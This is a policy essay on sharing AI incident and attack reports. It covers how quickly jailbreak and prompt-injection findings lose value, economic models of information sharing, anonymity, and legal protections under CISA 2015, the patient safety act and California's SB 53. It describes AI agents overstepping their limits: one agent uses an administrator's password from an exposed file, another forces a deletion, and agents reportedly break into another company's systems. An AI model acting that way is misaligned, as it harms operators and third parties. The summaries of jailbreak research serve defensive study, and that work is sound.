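Reports of attacks on AI systems often involve jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, or prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. Attackers can change the exact text of either as easily as a file fingerprint, but the underlying method is harder to change and so sits closer to the top of Bianco's pyramid.

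*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow et al., 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated. The researchers trained a detector on the first month of a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months, which is slow compared with phishing pages. Retraining it every week on its own judgments, without new human labels, kept the miss rate at 0.3% when the researchers allowed one false alarm per thousand harmless requests. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually.

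The data covers only jailbreaks that people wrote by hand for repeated use, presumably without trying to evade the detector. Attackers who could test their prompts against the detector might make it obsolete much faster.

Later tests suggest that attack methods lose effectiveness unevenly. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series, counting an attack as successful only if the model gave a concrete and complete answer to the harmful request. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within the same series. But *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published methods and found that 20 of them succeeded at least half the time on six or more of 10 models. The two studies used different methods and models, so they don't give a common rate of decay, but some published methods evidently still work on some models.

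An attack may also work against only one model from the start. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that attacks tuned to one model don't always work on others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyzed a large public competition, found that most successful attacks were specific to one model and one harmful behavior, though a significant minority worked more widely with small changes.

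*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that in a later competition, a group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked across nine models and produced 21 of the 41 harmful behaviors in the test. A developer who read only that "a competitor's agent obeyed hidden instructions" could not check for those attacks. But the researchers found the group by comparing successful attacks with each other, so the organization that reports the first case may not know how widely it applies.

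How long an attack stays useful also depends on what the developer protects most carefully. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one as in the other. The institute still found jailbreaks that worked across many types of harmful request in every system it tested. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives typical times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A report on a biological jailbreak may therefore become obsolete much sooner than one on a less protected topic.

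Old methods can keep working because some developers haven't adopted known defenses. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the safety research organization FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack with existing defenses. The cost of breaking a model ranged from $58 to more than $14,000. Developers can't update copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak can remain useful against those copies long after it stops working on the developer's own service.

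It is also hard to confirm that an attack has stopped working. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) ran each prompt ten times and scored how harmful the responses were. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an attack no longer works. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row, and that chance drops below 5% only at 29 attempts.

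Competition organizers can make up for the declining value of old attacks by collecting new ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists repeated rounds of a prompt-injection competition that the security company Gray Swan and its partners ran between late 2025 and August 2026. A developer that tests its agents against reported attacks may find a steady supply of recent ones more useful than a single very detailed report.

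All of these measurements concern attacks, and details of accidents probably lose value differently. Attackers may abandon an address or a prompt because defenders have learned about it. The deletion that Bellmoor's agent forced didn't depend on other companies being unaware of the danger, so publishing the report wouldn't make the next agent fail in some new way. The lesson loses value when developers change how their agents handle errors and when customers limit the agents' access. These changes could come quickly at one company and take years at another. Bellmoor's warning about stowctl 5.1 would remain useful as long as people ran that version.

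### Releasing the details later

Instead of removing details permanently, an organization can share a sanitized report at once and release the full one when disclosure is less dangerous. This delay preserves information that nobody could reconstruct from the sanitized version, but it serves some readers much better than others. Iklody and colleagues distinguish between users who block threats, who want to avoid false alarms, and analysts who compare attackers over time, who need reliable historical data and even want to see the false alarms. A year-old address may be valuable to these analysts even though it is nearly useless for blocking threats.

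*JailbreaksOverTime* shows that old details can still be useful. Most of its jailbreaks were of little use as warnings by 2025, but their dates and exact wording let Piet and colleagues measure how attacks had changed. They could not have run the same experiment with monthly totals or paraphrases. They recovered some of the material from archived copies of an unmaintained website.

Old indicators can also reveal past intrusions, which Paine lists among their benefits. This works only if the recipient still has the relevant logs. A company that keeps its agents' logs for 30 days can't search them for a pattern that the clinic reveals after six months. To help others find cases they missed, the clinic would have to release the pattern within weeks, even if it held back the rest for longer.

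Only some reasons for secrecy weaken with time. A system prompt may stop being a trade secret once the developer has replaced it, but the patient whose operation the clinic postponed has the same interest in privacy years later. Old details can also identify a company. The month of Bellmoor's model update would be just as revealing a year later, because anyone could still look up when each developer had released its models.

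Waiting does not always remove the danger that attackers will use the details. The malware that Davanian and Faloutsos studied still relied on weaknesses that had been public for years, and *Jailbreak Foundry* found published methods that still worked on many models. Checking whether the owners of affected systems have fixed them is therefore better than waiting a fixed period, such as 90 days. But without any deadline, an organization could postpone publication forever by never finishing its repairs. A reasonable compromise is to set a review date and require a specific reason for keeping each remaining detail secret after that date.

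The organization also has to preserve the evidence in the meantime. Researchers may find that an old phishing address now leads to a harmless page, or that the developer has withdrawn the model whose failure they want to rerun. Without the model, they would depend on the original trace, the tool versions and the instructions. If the clinic wants to publish its full report in a year, it has to save these before its routine log deletion removes them.

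## Why organizations hold back, and whether anonymity brings more reports

An organization that has kept its evidence still has to decide whether to share it. If Bellmoor writes a detailed report, it pays for the engineers' time and the legal review, and it risks losing customers or being sued. Nearly all the benefit goes to companies that avoid a similar deletion. Suppose the report would cost Bellmoor $100,000, counting the risk, and save 20 other companies $20,000 each. The 21 companies together would gain $300,000 from the report, but Bellmoor would lose $100,000 by sharing it.

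Sanitizing the report makes it less risky for Bellmoor to share but also less useful to the 20 others. It is worth doing if it persuades enough otherwise silent organizations to report.

### Sharing as a substitute for a company's own security

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two companies that each decide how much to spend on protecting their data. Company A spends x and loses L if somebody breaches its data. It also benefits from y, the part of company B's security work that B shares. If P is the probability of a breach, A chooses the x that minimizes its expected cost:

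> P(x, y) × L + x

The model assumes that A's own spending and B's help both make a breach less likely, with diminishing returns, and that B's help never makes A's own spending more worthwhile. It leaves out embarrassment, lawyers and competition by assuming that sharing costs nothing and that neither company gains when the other suffers a breach.

In the simplest version, a dollar of B's shared work replaces a dollar of A's own. Suppose each company would spend $90,000 alone, and each shares half of its work. Each then cuts its spending to $60,000 and gets $30,000 worth of work from the other. Together they save $60,000, and each is exactly as secure as before.

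With other formulas for P, security can rise or fall. In one of the paper's examples, with L = 100, help worth 3 units lets a company cut its spending from 9 units to 4 while its chance of a breach drops from 10% to 5%. In another, spending falls from 1.70 to 1.56 and the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company's total expected cost falls in both cases.

These results hold only if somebody enforces the sharing. If the companies can choose how much to share, A has a reason to stop. Once A shares nothing, B has to spend the full $90,000 on its own security. B still shares half of that, so A needs to spend only $45,000. A saves $15,000, and B pays $30,000 more. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without further incentives neither company will share anything. (The paper prints the key inequality with the wrong sign, but its text makes clear that a company's costs rise with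 its own sharing.) At this point B neither gains nor loses by sharing, because sharing is free and A has nothing left to withdraw. Any cost of sharing, such as an hour of a lawyer's time, would be enough to make B stop too.

Even when companies have to share information, they can also free-ride by spending too little on security, because each ignores how its spending benefits the others. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member of a sharing center for the losses the other members suffer, minus a fixed subsidy. To set the charges, the center would have to know what every breach cost and how well each member's security worked, which members may not want to reveal. They also cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC.

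In the model, sharing vague reports counts the same as sharing few. Requiring members to report would not end free-riding, because a member could comply with a report like the clinic's three sentences.

### When competitors gain from sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. Two companies with competing products choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing can now drive customers away if the information leaks. But it can also make customers trust one company's product more, because they know the other company is helping it prevent breaches.

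A can profit from this even though the extra customers go to B. B raises its price as demand grows, and A can then raise its own without losing as many customers. The effect matters most when the two products are close substitutes, since price competition would otherwise be fierce. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore predict more sharing in competitive industries. They also predict more sharing by large companies, which spread the benefit over more sales.

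In this model, when one company shares more or spends more on security, the other does more of both, whereas in the model of Gordon and colleagues it would cut its spending. The companies still share less than would be best for society, because each ignores some of the benefit to its competitor and to customers. The model can't show whether sharing everything would ever pay, because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the cost of leaks eventually outweighs the gain.

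The hopeful result depends on how customers react. If one company's sharing makes customers trust the other company less, neither shares anything. Free-riding also returns if security costs grow with sales, because shared information then lowers the competitor's cost per sale and helps it undercut the company that shared.

Frontier AI developers are large and sell similar products, so this model predicts more sharing among them if sharing reassures customers. But news that a coding agent had destroyed a customer's backups might make buyers wary of all coding agents, in which case the model predicts that developers would keep incidents to themselves. Anonymity could help by making leaks less damaging. A developer could advertise that it belongs to a sharing group without revealing which reports are its own.

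### Who contributed to a community of 4,000

Neither paper tested its model on real companies. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition provides some evidence of what people do when sharing is easy. A security specialist at Sophos founded it in March 2020, and its volunteers pooled web domains that criminals were using to exploit the pandemic. Anyone could join, and the resulting blocklist was free for all to use. For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined openly as researchers and measured what happened.

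| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Members after three months | Over 4,000 |
| Users accepted into the group for submitting indicators | 738 |
| Users who submitted any | 47 |
| Users who made 90% of the submissions | 10 |
| Internet addresses that had used the blocklist by May 2020 | Over 60,000 |

Only about 5% of the domains these users submitted reached the blocklist, where they made up 1.2% of the entries. Security companies supplied most of the rest. The coalition automatically accepted a domain only if at least 10 of the 84 scanners on VirusTotal, a service that combines many companies' security tools, had already flagged it as malicious. This rule kept mistakes rare but rejected newly discovered malicious domains, which were the main thing volunteers could have added.

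The blocklist was still useful. Browsers or the organizations that manage domain names had acted against 58.4% of its domains before the coalition listed them, so the list gave defenders extra protection against the other 41.6%. Those existing defenses had been faster for only 25.1% of the domains with pandemic-related names, but such domains made up less than 3% of the list. Quad9, a service that blocks malicious domains for its users, at one point blocked only 30% of the listed domains. After it apparently began using the list in May 2020, it blocked almost all of them.

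Free-riding could explain why so few of the coalition's many users contributed, but many members may have had nothing to submit. Bouwman and colleagues suggest that the coalition's openness may also have discouraged contributions, since strangers could see sensitive indicators and other companies could use them commercially. PhishTank, a volunteer project for reporting phishing sites, had a similar imbalance, with 10 people making about 70% of the submissions.

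Fear of embarrassment probably explains little of why organizations held back, because a criminal's domain name reveals almost nothing about who reported it. Hiding contributors' names would probably not have brought in many more contributors. Participation in CISA's indicator program also fell after 2020, even though CISA hides where each indicator came from. Reports of AI accidents are more sensitive and take longer to write, so anonymity could matter more for them, but it wouldn't reduce the work of writing them.

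### Lawsuits as a reason for silence

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames liability for organizations holding back. When he began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, he expected companies and governments to collect and share incidents too. Eight years later, they have not done so in the way he hoped.

People who sue over an injury must show that they were harmed, and an incident report records harm. American courts also let plaintiffs demand a company's internal documents, a process called discovery. The detailed, honest account that engineers need to prevent a repeat is therefore also the document a plaintiff's lawyer would most like to find. McGregor points to a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. He also mentions a settlement by the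 chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide and a growing number of product liability suits against OpenAI.

If McGregor is right, liability discourages companies from writing reports at all, and sanitization can't fully solve that problem. Removing Bellmoor's name from the shared version might keep Quillmere's lawyers from learning about the report. But if Quillmere sued anyway, its lawyers could demand the original from Bellmoor's files.

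McGregor says many companies instead collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without describing an event as a harm. He advises companies to gather incident information internally and have their lawyers turn it into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make a company's own products safer, but the requirements would be a poor substitute for a shared report because a list of fixes, like Bellmoor's, can omit some of the causes.

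The backers of the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) are more optimistic. In Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, says there has been "very little pushback" and that companies "want to share". Members would have to send SAFE a confidential report within four business days of an incident and, when appropriate, publish preliminary facts within 30 days. They would also have to preserve prompts, traces and permissions, which plaintiffs would ask for. Yet SAFE has no formal safe harbor to protect members from legal consequences.

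Soriano's statement is weak evidence about how companies will behave, because he helps promote the proposal and was describing reactions to a draft. Supporting a sharing program is also much easier than contributing to it, as the COVID-19 coalition found. McGregor argues from years of experience and the direction of recent court cases, but he doesn't say how many companies have withheld reports because of liability.

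Both could be right. Security staff are used to exchanging information about attacks and may well want to share, while their companies' lawyers object. McGregor also expects security incidents to be politically easier to collect than other harms, and SAFE focuses on security. Its members would report agents that break into other organizations' systems, expose confidential information or keep probing a target after their operator suspects they lack permission. Bellmoor's agent used access it already had, so the accident might not qualify. SAFE could therefore receive many reports and still miss accidents like Bellmoor's.

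### More reports or more detail

An illustration with invented numbers shows how the amount of detail and the number of reports interact. Let d be the share of detail that a report keeps, from 0 to 1. Suppose 100 incidents occur, and organizations would report all of them if they could leave out every sensitive detail, but only 20 if they had to include everything. The number of reports is:

> N = 100 × (1 − 0.8d)

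If each report has a value of d, the total value is N × d, or 100d − 80d². This peaks at d = 0.625, where organizations send 50 reports with a total value of about 31. At full detail (d = 1), they send 20 reports with a total value of 20.

Now suppose some form of protection halves the deterrent, from 0.8 to 0.4.

| Detail kept (d) | Reports, deterrent 0.8 | Total value | Reports, deterrent 0.4 | Total value |
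|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 22.5 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.625 | 50 | 31 | 75 | 47 |
| 0.7 | 44 | 30.8 | 72 | 50.4 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |

With protection, full detail is best and yields 60, almost twice the best result without protection. Under these assumptions, sanitization is no longer worthwhile if at least half of the incidents would be reported in full.

The assumption that value rises steadily with detail may be wrong. An engineer may need the whole sequence of events before she can fix anything. If reports are useless to her below d = 0.7, the best choice without protection moves from 0.625 to 0.7, and the total value stays almost the same, at 30.8. But a program that stayed at 0.625 would give her nothing. When nobody knows where the threshold is, keeping somewhat too much detail is safer than keeping too little. A regulator who only counts incidents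 would prefer a low d, because more organizations would report.

The illustration also treats all details alike, although some are sensitive but not very useful. Suppose that removing only names and quotations halved the deterrent and reduced each report's value by a tenth. Organizations would then send 60 reports worth 0.9 each, for a total of 54, without any change in the law. The light version of Bellmoor's report shows that a sanitized report can keep most of its value, but not that this kind of sanitization would bring in more reports.

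The real total could also be lower than these figures suggest. Serious incidents are probably the most likely to lead to lawsuits, so the missing reports may be the most valuable.

### Evidence that protection increases reporting

The strongest evidence comes from a randomized experiment on workplace harassment. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by phone (2,245 of them, according to the researchers' summary on VoxDev). They asked some workers directly whether their supervisor had harassed them. For others they used "hard garbling", in which the survey automatically records a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the workers say, so nobody who sees a complaint can tell whether the worker made it.

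A later abstract by González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues gives slightly revised increases, along with the reporting rates under direct questioning. The third column below is calculated from these figures.

| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Reported with garbling | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | About 5.9% | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | About 6.7% | 271% |
| Threatening behavior | 9.9% | About 14.4% | 45% |

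Researchers can still estimate the overall harassment rate from garbled answers because they know how often the survey adds a complaint. Suppose the survey automatically records a complaint for 20% of workers, whatever they answer, and 25% of all records are complaints. The automatic complaints account for 20 percentage points. The other 5 come from the 80% of workers whose own answers the survey recorded, so about 6% of those workers reported harassment.

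Boudreau and colleagues also tried removing identifiers showing which team a worker belonged to. This form of sanitization did not significantly increase reporting, and it made statistics for individual teams impossible to calculate. Workers evidently responded to being able to deny having complained, which removing team identifiers did not make possible.

An AI sharing program could use garbling for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company's agent has used someone else's password in the past three months. It wouldn't work for detailed accounts, because engineers could waste weeks on an invented accident.

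Denmark's experience with aviation is more like incident reporting, but the evidence is weaker. In August 2001 a new law required pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report safety problems. ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to an international aviation conference, states that flight safety reports rose by more than 75% over the next two years. Air traffic controllers also began reporting many events that the authority had never heard about. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) states that people had previously kept quiet about aircraft flying too close together because they feared punishment.

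The law made reporting compulsory and confidential and protected people who filed reports from punishment, all at the same time. The increase therefore can't show how much confidentiality contributed. The paper also includes no comparison with a similar country that kept its old rules.

Hospital studies also make it hard to isolate the effect of anonymity. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* cites a hospital where incident reports increased by 33.6% with an anonymous and confidential electronic system, but some of the increase may have come from the new system being easier to use. Reporting also improved at two Australian hospitals described in *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, but they had introduced staff education, new ways to report and better feedback at the same time.

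Much of the other evidence from medicine is opinion. In the study of nurses, 58.6% said anonymous or confidential reporting would encourage them to report, but nearly as many wanted feedback on what happened to their reports. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviewed earlier research and counted 75 mentions of features of the reporting process that encourage reporting. Of these, 16 were about anonymity or confidentiality and 15 were about simpler reporting. *The Impact of Anonymity in Emergency Medicine Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* surveyed 1,002 trainee doctors about meetings where they discuss cases that went wrong. Trainees whose meetings kept cases anonymous were more likely to describe the meetings as non-punitive, but there were no other significant differences.

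These results all concern individuals, who mostly fear punishment by an employer or a regulator. A company also has to consider its customers, competitors and future lawsuits, and its lawyers may assume that somebody will eventually identify it. That assumption could easily be right if there are only eight frontier developers, as in the earlier illustration. The evidence therefore makes it plausible that protection would bring in more AI incident reports, but it gives no basis for choosing between 0.8 and 0.4 in the formula.

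Anonymity, unlike confidentiality, also prevents investigators from asking the reporter for missing details. *Development and implementation of a radiation therapy incident learning system* describes a hospital reporting system whose designers decided against anonymous reports partly for this reason. They also worried that offering anonymity would suggest to staff that reporting was dangerous. They chose to keep reports confidential and not to use them for punishment. After an AI accident, asking questions could be more useful than anything in the original report. Bellmoor's engineers might not think to mention the 50-line limit until somebody asked what the agent had been able to see.

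## Legal protection as a substitute for removing details

If investigators know a report came from Bellmoor, they can ask Bellmoor questions, but the answers could be used in court. A safe harbor is a legal rule that shields an organization from specified consequences of sharing information. Suppose Bellmoor's lawyers want to cut the sentence about the unread alerts only because it could help somebody sue. If a safe harbor removed that risk, they could leave the sentence in.

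The lawyers would need to know exactly what the law prevents, because each risk calls for a different legal protection. A customer might sue Bellmoor for disclosing confidential information. Quillmere might sue over the deletion and use the report as evidence. A regulator might impose a fine based on the report.

| Protection | What it would prevent |
|---|---|
| Immunity for sharing | A claim that Bellmoor broke the law by passing on the information |
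| Privilege for the report | Quillmere obtaining the report or using it in court |
| Limit on regulatory use | A fine based on the report |
| Exemption from public-records laws | A rival or journalist getting the report from a government agency |
| Immunity for the incident | Any claim over the deletion itself |

The previous section put Bellmoor's cost of writing a detailed report at $100,000. Suppose $10,000 of this is staff time, $15,000 is the risk of a claim over the sharing, $45,000 is the risk of strengthening Quillmere's case, and $30,000 is the risk of losing customers. Immunity for sharing would lower the cost to $85,000, and adding a privilege would lower it to $40,000. Bellmoor would still lose money by reporting, but a subsidy or a legal duty to report would meet less resistance.

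### What the 2015 act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law behind CISA's indicator feed, mainly grants companies immunity for voluntarily sharing information with the federal government or with each other.

The act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". The U.S. Code (2024) defines an indicator as any information needed to describe or identify one of several things, including a security vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, and the actual or potential harm from an incident. Any other attribute of a threat also counts, unless another law forbids disclosing it. This definition covers much more than the addresses and file fingerprints that security staff usually call indicators. The bank analyst's note that a program sends copied passwords to a certain address every night would qualify. Recipients of CISA's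 feed complained about missing context even though the law protected companies that supplied it, so broader protection would probably not have solved that problem.

The U.S. Code requires a company to review an indicator, or run software over it, before sharing it. The company has to remove any information that it knows is about a specific individual and that isn't directly related to the threat. The bank would have to remove Maria Lindqvist's name. If the attackers had impersonated her to fool her colleagues, her name might be directly related to the threat and could stay. The act doesn't require the bank to hide its own name or the date, so most of the sanitization described so far is voluntary under this law.

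The U.S. Code requires courts to promptly dismiss any claim against a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in accordance with the act. A company that shares with the federal government must generally use the process set up by the Department of Homeland Security. The immunity covers only the sharing, so having warned other banks would not protect the bank if its customers sued over their stolen passwords. The act also creates no privilege that would keep the bank's original records out of court.

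Competitors who exchange indicators are exempt from antitrust law, though they still can't fix prices or trade customer lists. The exemption would matter to eight frontier developers that wanted to compare failures. Recipients must also obey lawful restrictions that the sender places on an indicator. This requirement arguably gives a label such as TLP:AMBER legal force in the United States, although the label isn't binding by itself.

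Indicators sent to the federal government get further protection. Agencies must withhold them when responding to public-records requests, and sending them doesn't waive trade-secret protection or any legal privilege, according to the U.S. Code. The act doesn't extend this protection of privilege to sharing between companies, so a lawyer may still want to remove a company's own analysis from what the company sends to a sharing center.

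Federal, state and local governments may not use shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement. They may use the indicators when writing cybersecurity rules, and federal agencies may use them to prosecute some crimes, including fraud, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Because the restriction covers only lawful activities, a company whose report shows that it broke a rule still risks enforcement.

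The act doesn't override contracts or trade-secret rights. If the clinic's contract with its vendor requires it to keep the agent's instructions secret, the clinic still can't share them. The act also doesn't let federal agencies withhold indicators from organizations that never contribute any, an obvious remedy for free-riding.

### The lapse of autumn 2025

The act expired on 30 September 2025, at the end of its ten-year term, as a government shutdown began. Companies went without its protection for six weeks, according to *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Congress then restored the act until the end of January 2026 and let it lapse again for a few days. On 3 February the president signed a renewal that lasted until 30 September 2026, according to *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), a summary by the law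 firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

A temporary spending bill then extended the law again, to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the two houses of Congress were still divided in November, when only the House version of the annual defense bill contained a ten-year extension. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it also limits how the government can influence speech, such as social media posts.

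If legal protection makes companies share more, removing it should have made them share less. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, expected an immediate chilling effect and cited a former defense adviser's prediction that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight". Another law firm, Goodwin (2025), suggested that companies consider sharing only facts that weren't legally privileged and wouldn't damage their reputation. A company that took this advice could still share a hostile address but might cut its explanation of how the attacker got in. The advice supports the idea that companies sanitize more when they lose legal protection, but it doesn't show how many did.

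Sharing did not collapse, and Computer Weekly wrote that the real effect appeared to have been limited. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. These are impressions rather than measurements. Counting indicators would not have revealed the effect Goodwin's advice might have had, because companies could have sent the same number with shorter explanations.

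The six-week lapse was too short to be a good test. Established members already had contracts and working relationships, and many probably expected Congress to restore the law. One Senate bill would have retroactively protected sharing during the gap. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, noted that anything shared before the expiry remained protected. The lapse suggests that experienced members don't stop sharing as soon as their protection ends, but it is weak evidence about a company such as Bellmoor that has never shared a detailed accident report.

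The evidence on what the act achieved while in force is not much better. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's sharing center, credits it with removing legal risks, real or perceived, and says the amount and quality of sharing have grown substantially since 2015. But the center has a stake in the law, and the growth could have other causes, such as an increase in attacks.

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, wants Congress to let the act expire. It argues that participation in the federal feed fell while the act was in force, and that industry centers and commercial services provide better context. But the act also protects companies that share through those centers and services, and they would lose that protection if the act expired. Abolishing only the feed would leave the protection in place.

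### Does the act cover an AI accident?

The act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action involving a computer system that could lead to "an unauthorized effort to adversely impact" that system or its information. This definition doesn't require a human attacker, though the word "effort" suggests that someone or something is trying to cause harm. The act defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help defeat a security control. The definition doesn't require anyone to have exploited the vulnerability, so an accident that exposes a weakness may be covered.

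The table below applies these definitions to incidents from earlier sections and to a typical jailbreak. The answers are interpretations of the text, not court rulings.

| Event | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an email make an office assistant leak data | Yes | An attacker exploits a vulnerability |
| The clinic's agent logs in with an administrator's password | Mostly | The password was a security control, and an exposed file helped the agent get past it |
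| Bellmoor's agent forces a deletion | Doubtful | The agent's account was allowed to delete the volume |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot to get dangerous instructions | Doubtful | The safeguard protects the public, not the computer system |
| A charity's chatbot gives harmful diet advice | No | Nothing threatened a computer system or its data |

Companies may still share information that falls outside the definitions, but the act won't protect them. Even the clinic would have trouble with some of its most useful details. The file that contained the password is plainly a vulnerability, but the instruction to leave no errors open by 6 a.m. is part of a procedure that may have led the agent to use the password. A cautious lawyer could find this connection too uncertain and cut the instruction.

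Bellmoor would have a harder time meeting the definitions. It could argue that the "volume in use" lock was a security control, but such locks mostly prevent accidents. The 50-line limit that hid the warning label has even less to do with security. Bellmoor would therefore have a reason to leave the limit out and present the accident as a problem with account permissions, which fits the definitions better.

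The act also excludes actions that solely violate a consumer product's terms of service, an exclusion that could apply to many jailbreaks. Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what is needed for AI. He would still like Congress to add terms for new threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. That change would help companies report attacks but not accidents like Bellmoor's.

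### The hospital privilege

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the reports of errors and near misses that American hospitals voluntarily send to patient safety organizations, outside bodies that analyze the reports and give advice. The protected material, which the act calls patient safety work product, includes reports, analyses and staff statements that a hospital prepares for such an organization. With narrow exceptions, an injured patient can't obtain this material through discovery or use it as evidence. People who knowingly disclose it without permission can face fines.

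The privilege doesn't cover medical records, bills or documents that the hospital keeps for other purposes. A patient who sues can still find out what treatment she received and question the staff under oath, but she can't demand the hospital's protected analysis of what went wrong. A similar law for AI would let Quillmere obtain the agent's trace, instructions and alert log while protecting the engineers' explanation of how those records fit together.

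A patient safety organization can publish material that doesn't identify the patient, the hospital or the person who reported the event. Federal rules give two ways to establish that material doesn't identify the hospital or the reporter. A statistical expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, even if readers combine the material with other information they could reasonably obtain. Or the organization can remove a specified list of identifiers, such as names, telephone numbers and license numbers, as long as it doesn't actually know that the remaining information could identify the hospital or the reporter.

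Removing listed identifiers can work when there are thousands of hospitals, but it would often fail with only eight frontier developers, because a type of product and the month of an update can be enough to identify one. The expert's test would suit developers better, although the expert would have to consider what language models can now find in public sources.

Hospitals and patients have repeatedly gone to court over what the privilege covers, especially when state law also requires the hospital to keep a record. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), Kentucky's Supreme Court held that a hospital couldn't use the federal privilege to withhold an incident report that state rules required. Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), which involved patients' right under the state constitution to see records of medical mistakes. But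 in *Daley v. Teruel* (2018), an Illinois appeals court upheld the privilege for reports that a hospital prepared for its patient safety organization.

An AI developer could face the same problem if it had to report an incident to a state and also wanted to send a protected analysis to a sharing body. Writing two separate documents would be safer, and the mandatory one would then probably contain fewer admissions.

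The federal health department's inspector general surveyed hospitals for *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019). More than half of general acute-care hospitals worked with one of these organizations. Nearly all of those hospitals found the arrangement valuable, and 80% said the feedback had helped prevent further harm. These are the hospitals' own judgments, and other safety programs could also have helped prevent harm. Some hospitals that did not participate thought the program duplicated their existing work. Uncertainty about the legal protection was still a concern 14 years after the act.

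The national results were much weaker. The act also provides for a network of databases to collect non-identifiable reports from across the country, but the network didn't publish any data until 2019. The inspector general linked the slow progress to the standard forms that organizations had to use to contribute. Legal privilege can make a hospital willing to give one trusted body a frank account, but it doesn't ensure that other hospitals learn much from it.

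### What AI laws shield and what they pass on

The main AI reporting laws require developers to report and give them much less protection from lawsuits than the hospital privilege would.

| Law | Protection for those who report | What others receive |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Exemption from public-records requests | An annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Officials must protect confidential information and trade secrets | No routine sharing of lessons with other developers |
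| The 2015 cybersecurity act, for comparison | Immunity for sharing and limits on regulatory use | Indicators with as much context as the sender includes |
| The 2005 patient safety act, for comparison | Privilege for the analysis | Advice to participating hospitals and non-identifiable data |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, so a competitor can't get them that way. But the exemption wouldn't stop Quillmere from demanding Bellmoor's own files in a lawsuit.

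California's annual summaries begin in 2027 and may contain very little useful signal. If the state receives three reports in a year, publishing only the count would give engineers nothing to fix, while a paragraph about each incident might identify its developer. Three reports would also be far below the minimum group sizes of 50 or 200 in the statistical publishing systems described earlier.

The numbers are likely to be small because SB 53 covers only very serious events. Loss of control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organization GovAI, reports that California officials said a break-in by OpenAI agents at the AI company Hugging Face did not meet the reporting threshold. Even a very detailed state summary would therefore have omitted it.

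SB 53 is more demanding about redactions in the safety frameworks and model reports that developers have to publish. A developer that removes something must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow. That description is close to a redaction statement, and California could usefully require something similar for its incident summaries. Engineers could then tell whether the cause of an incident was unknown or the state had withheld it.

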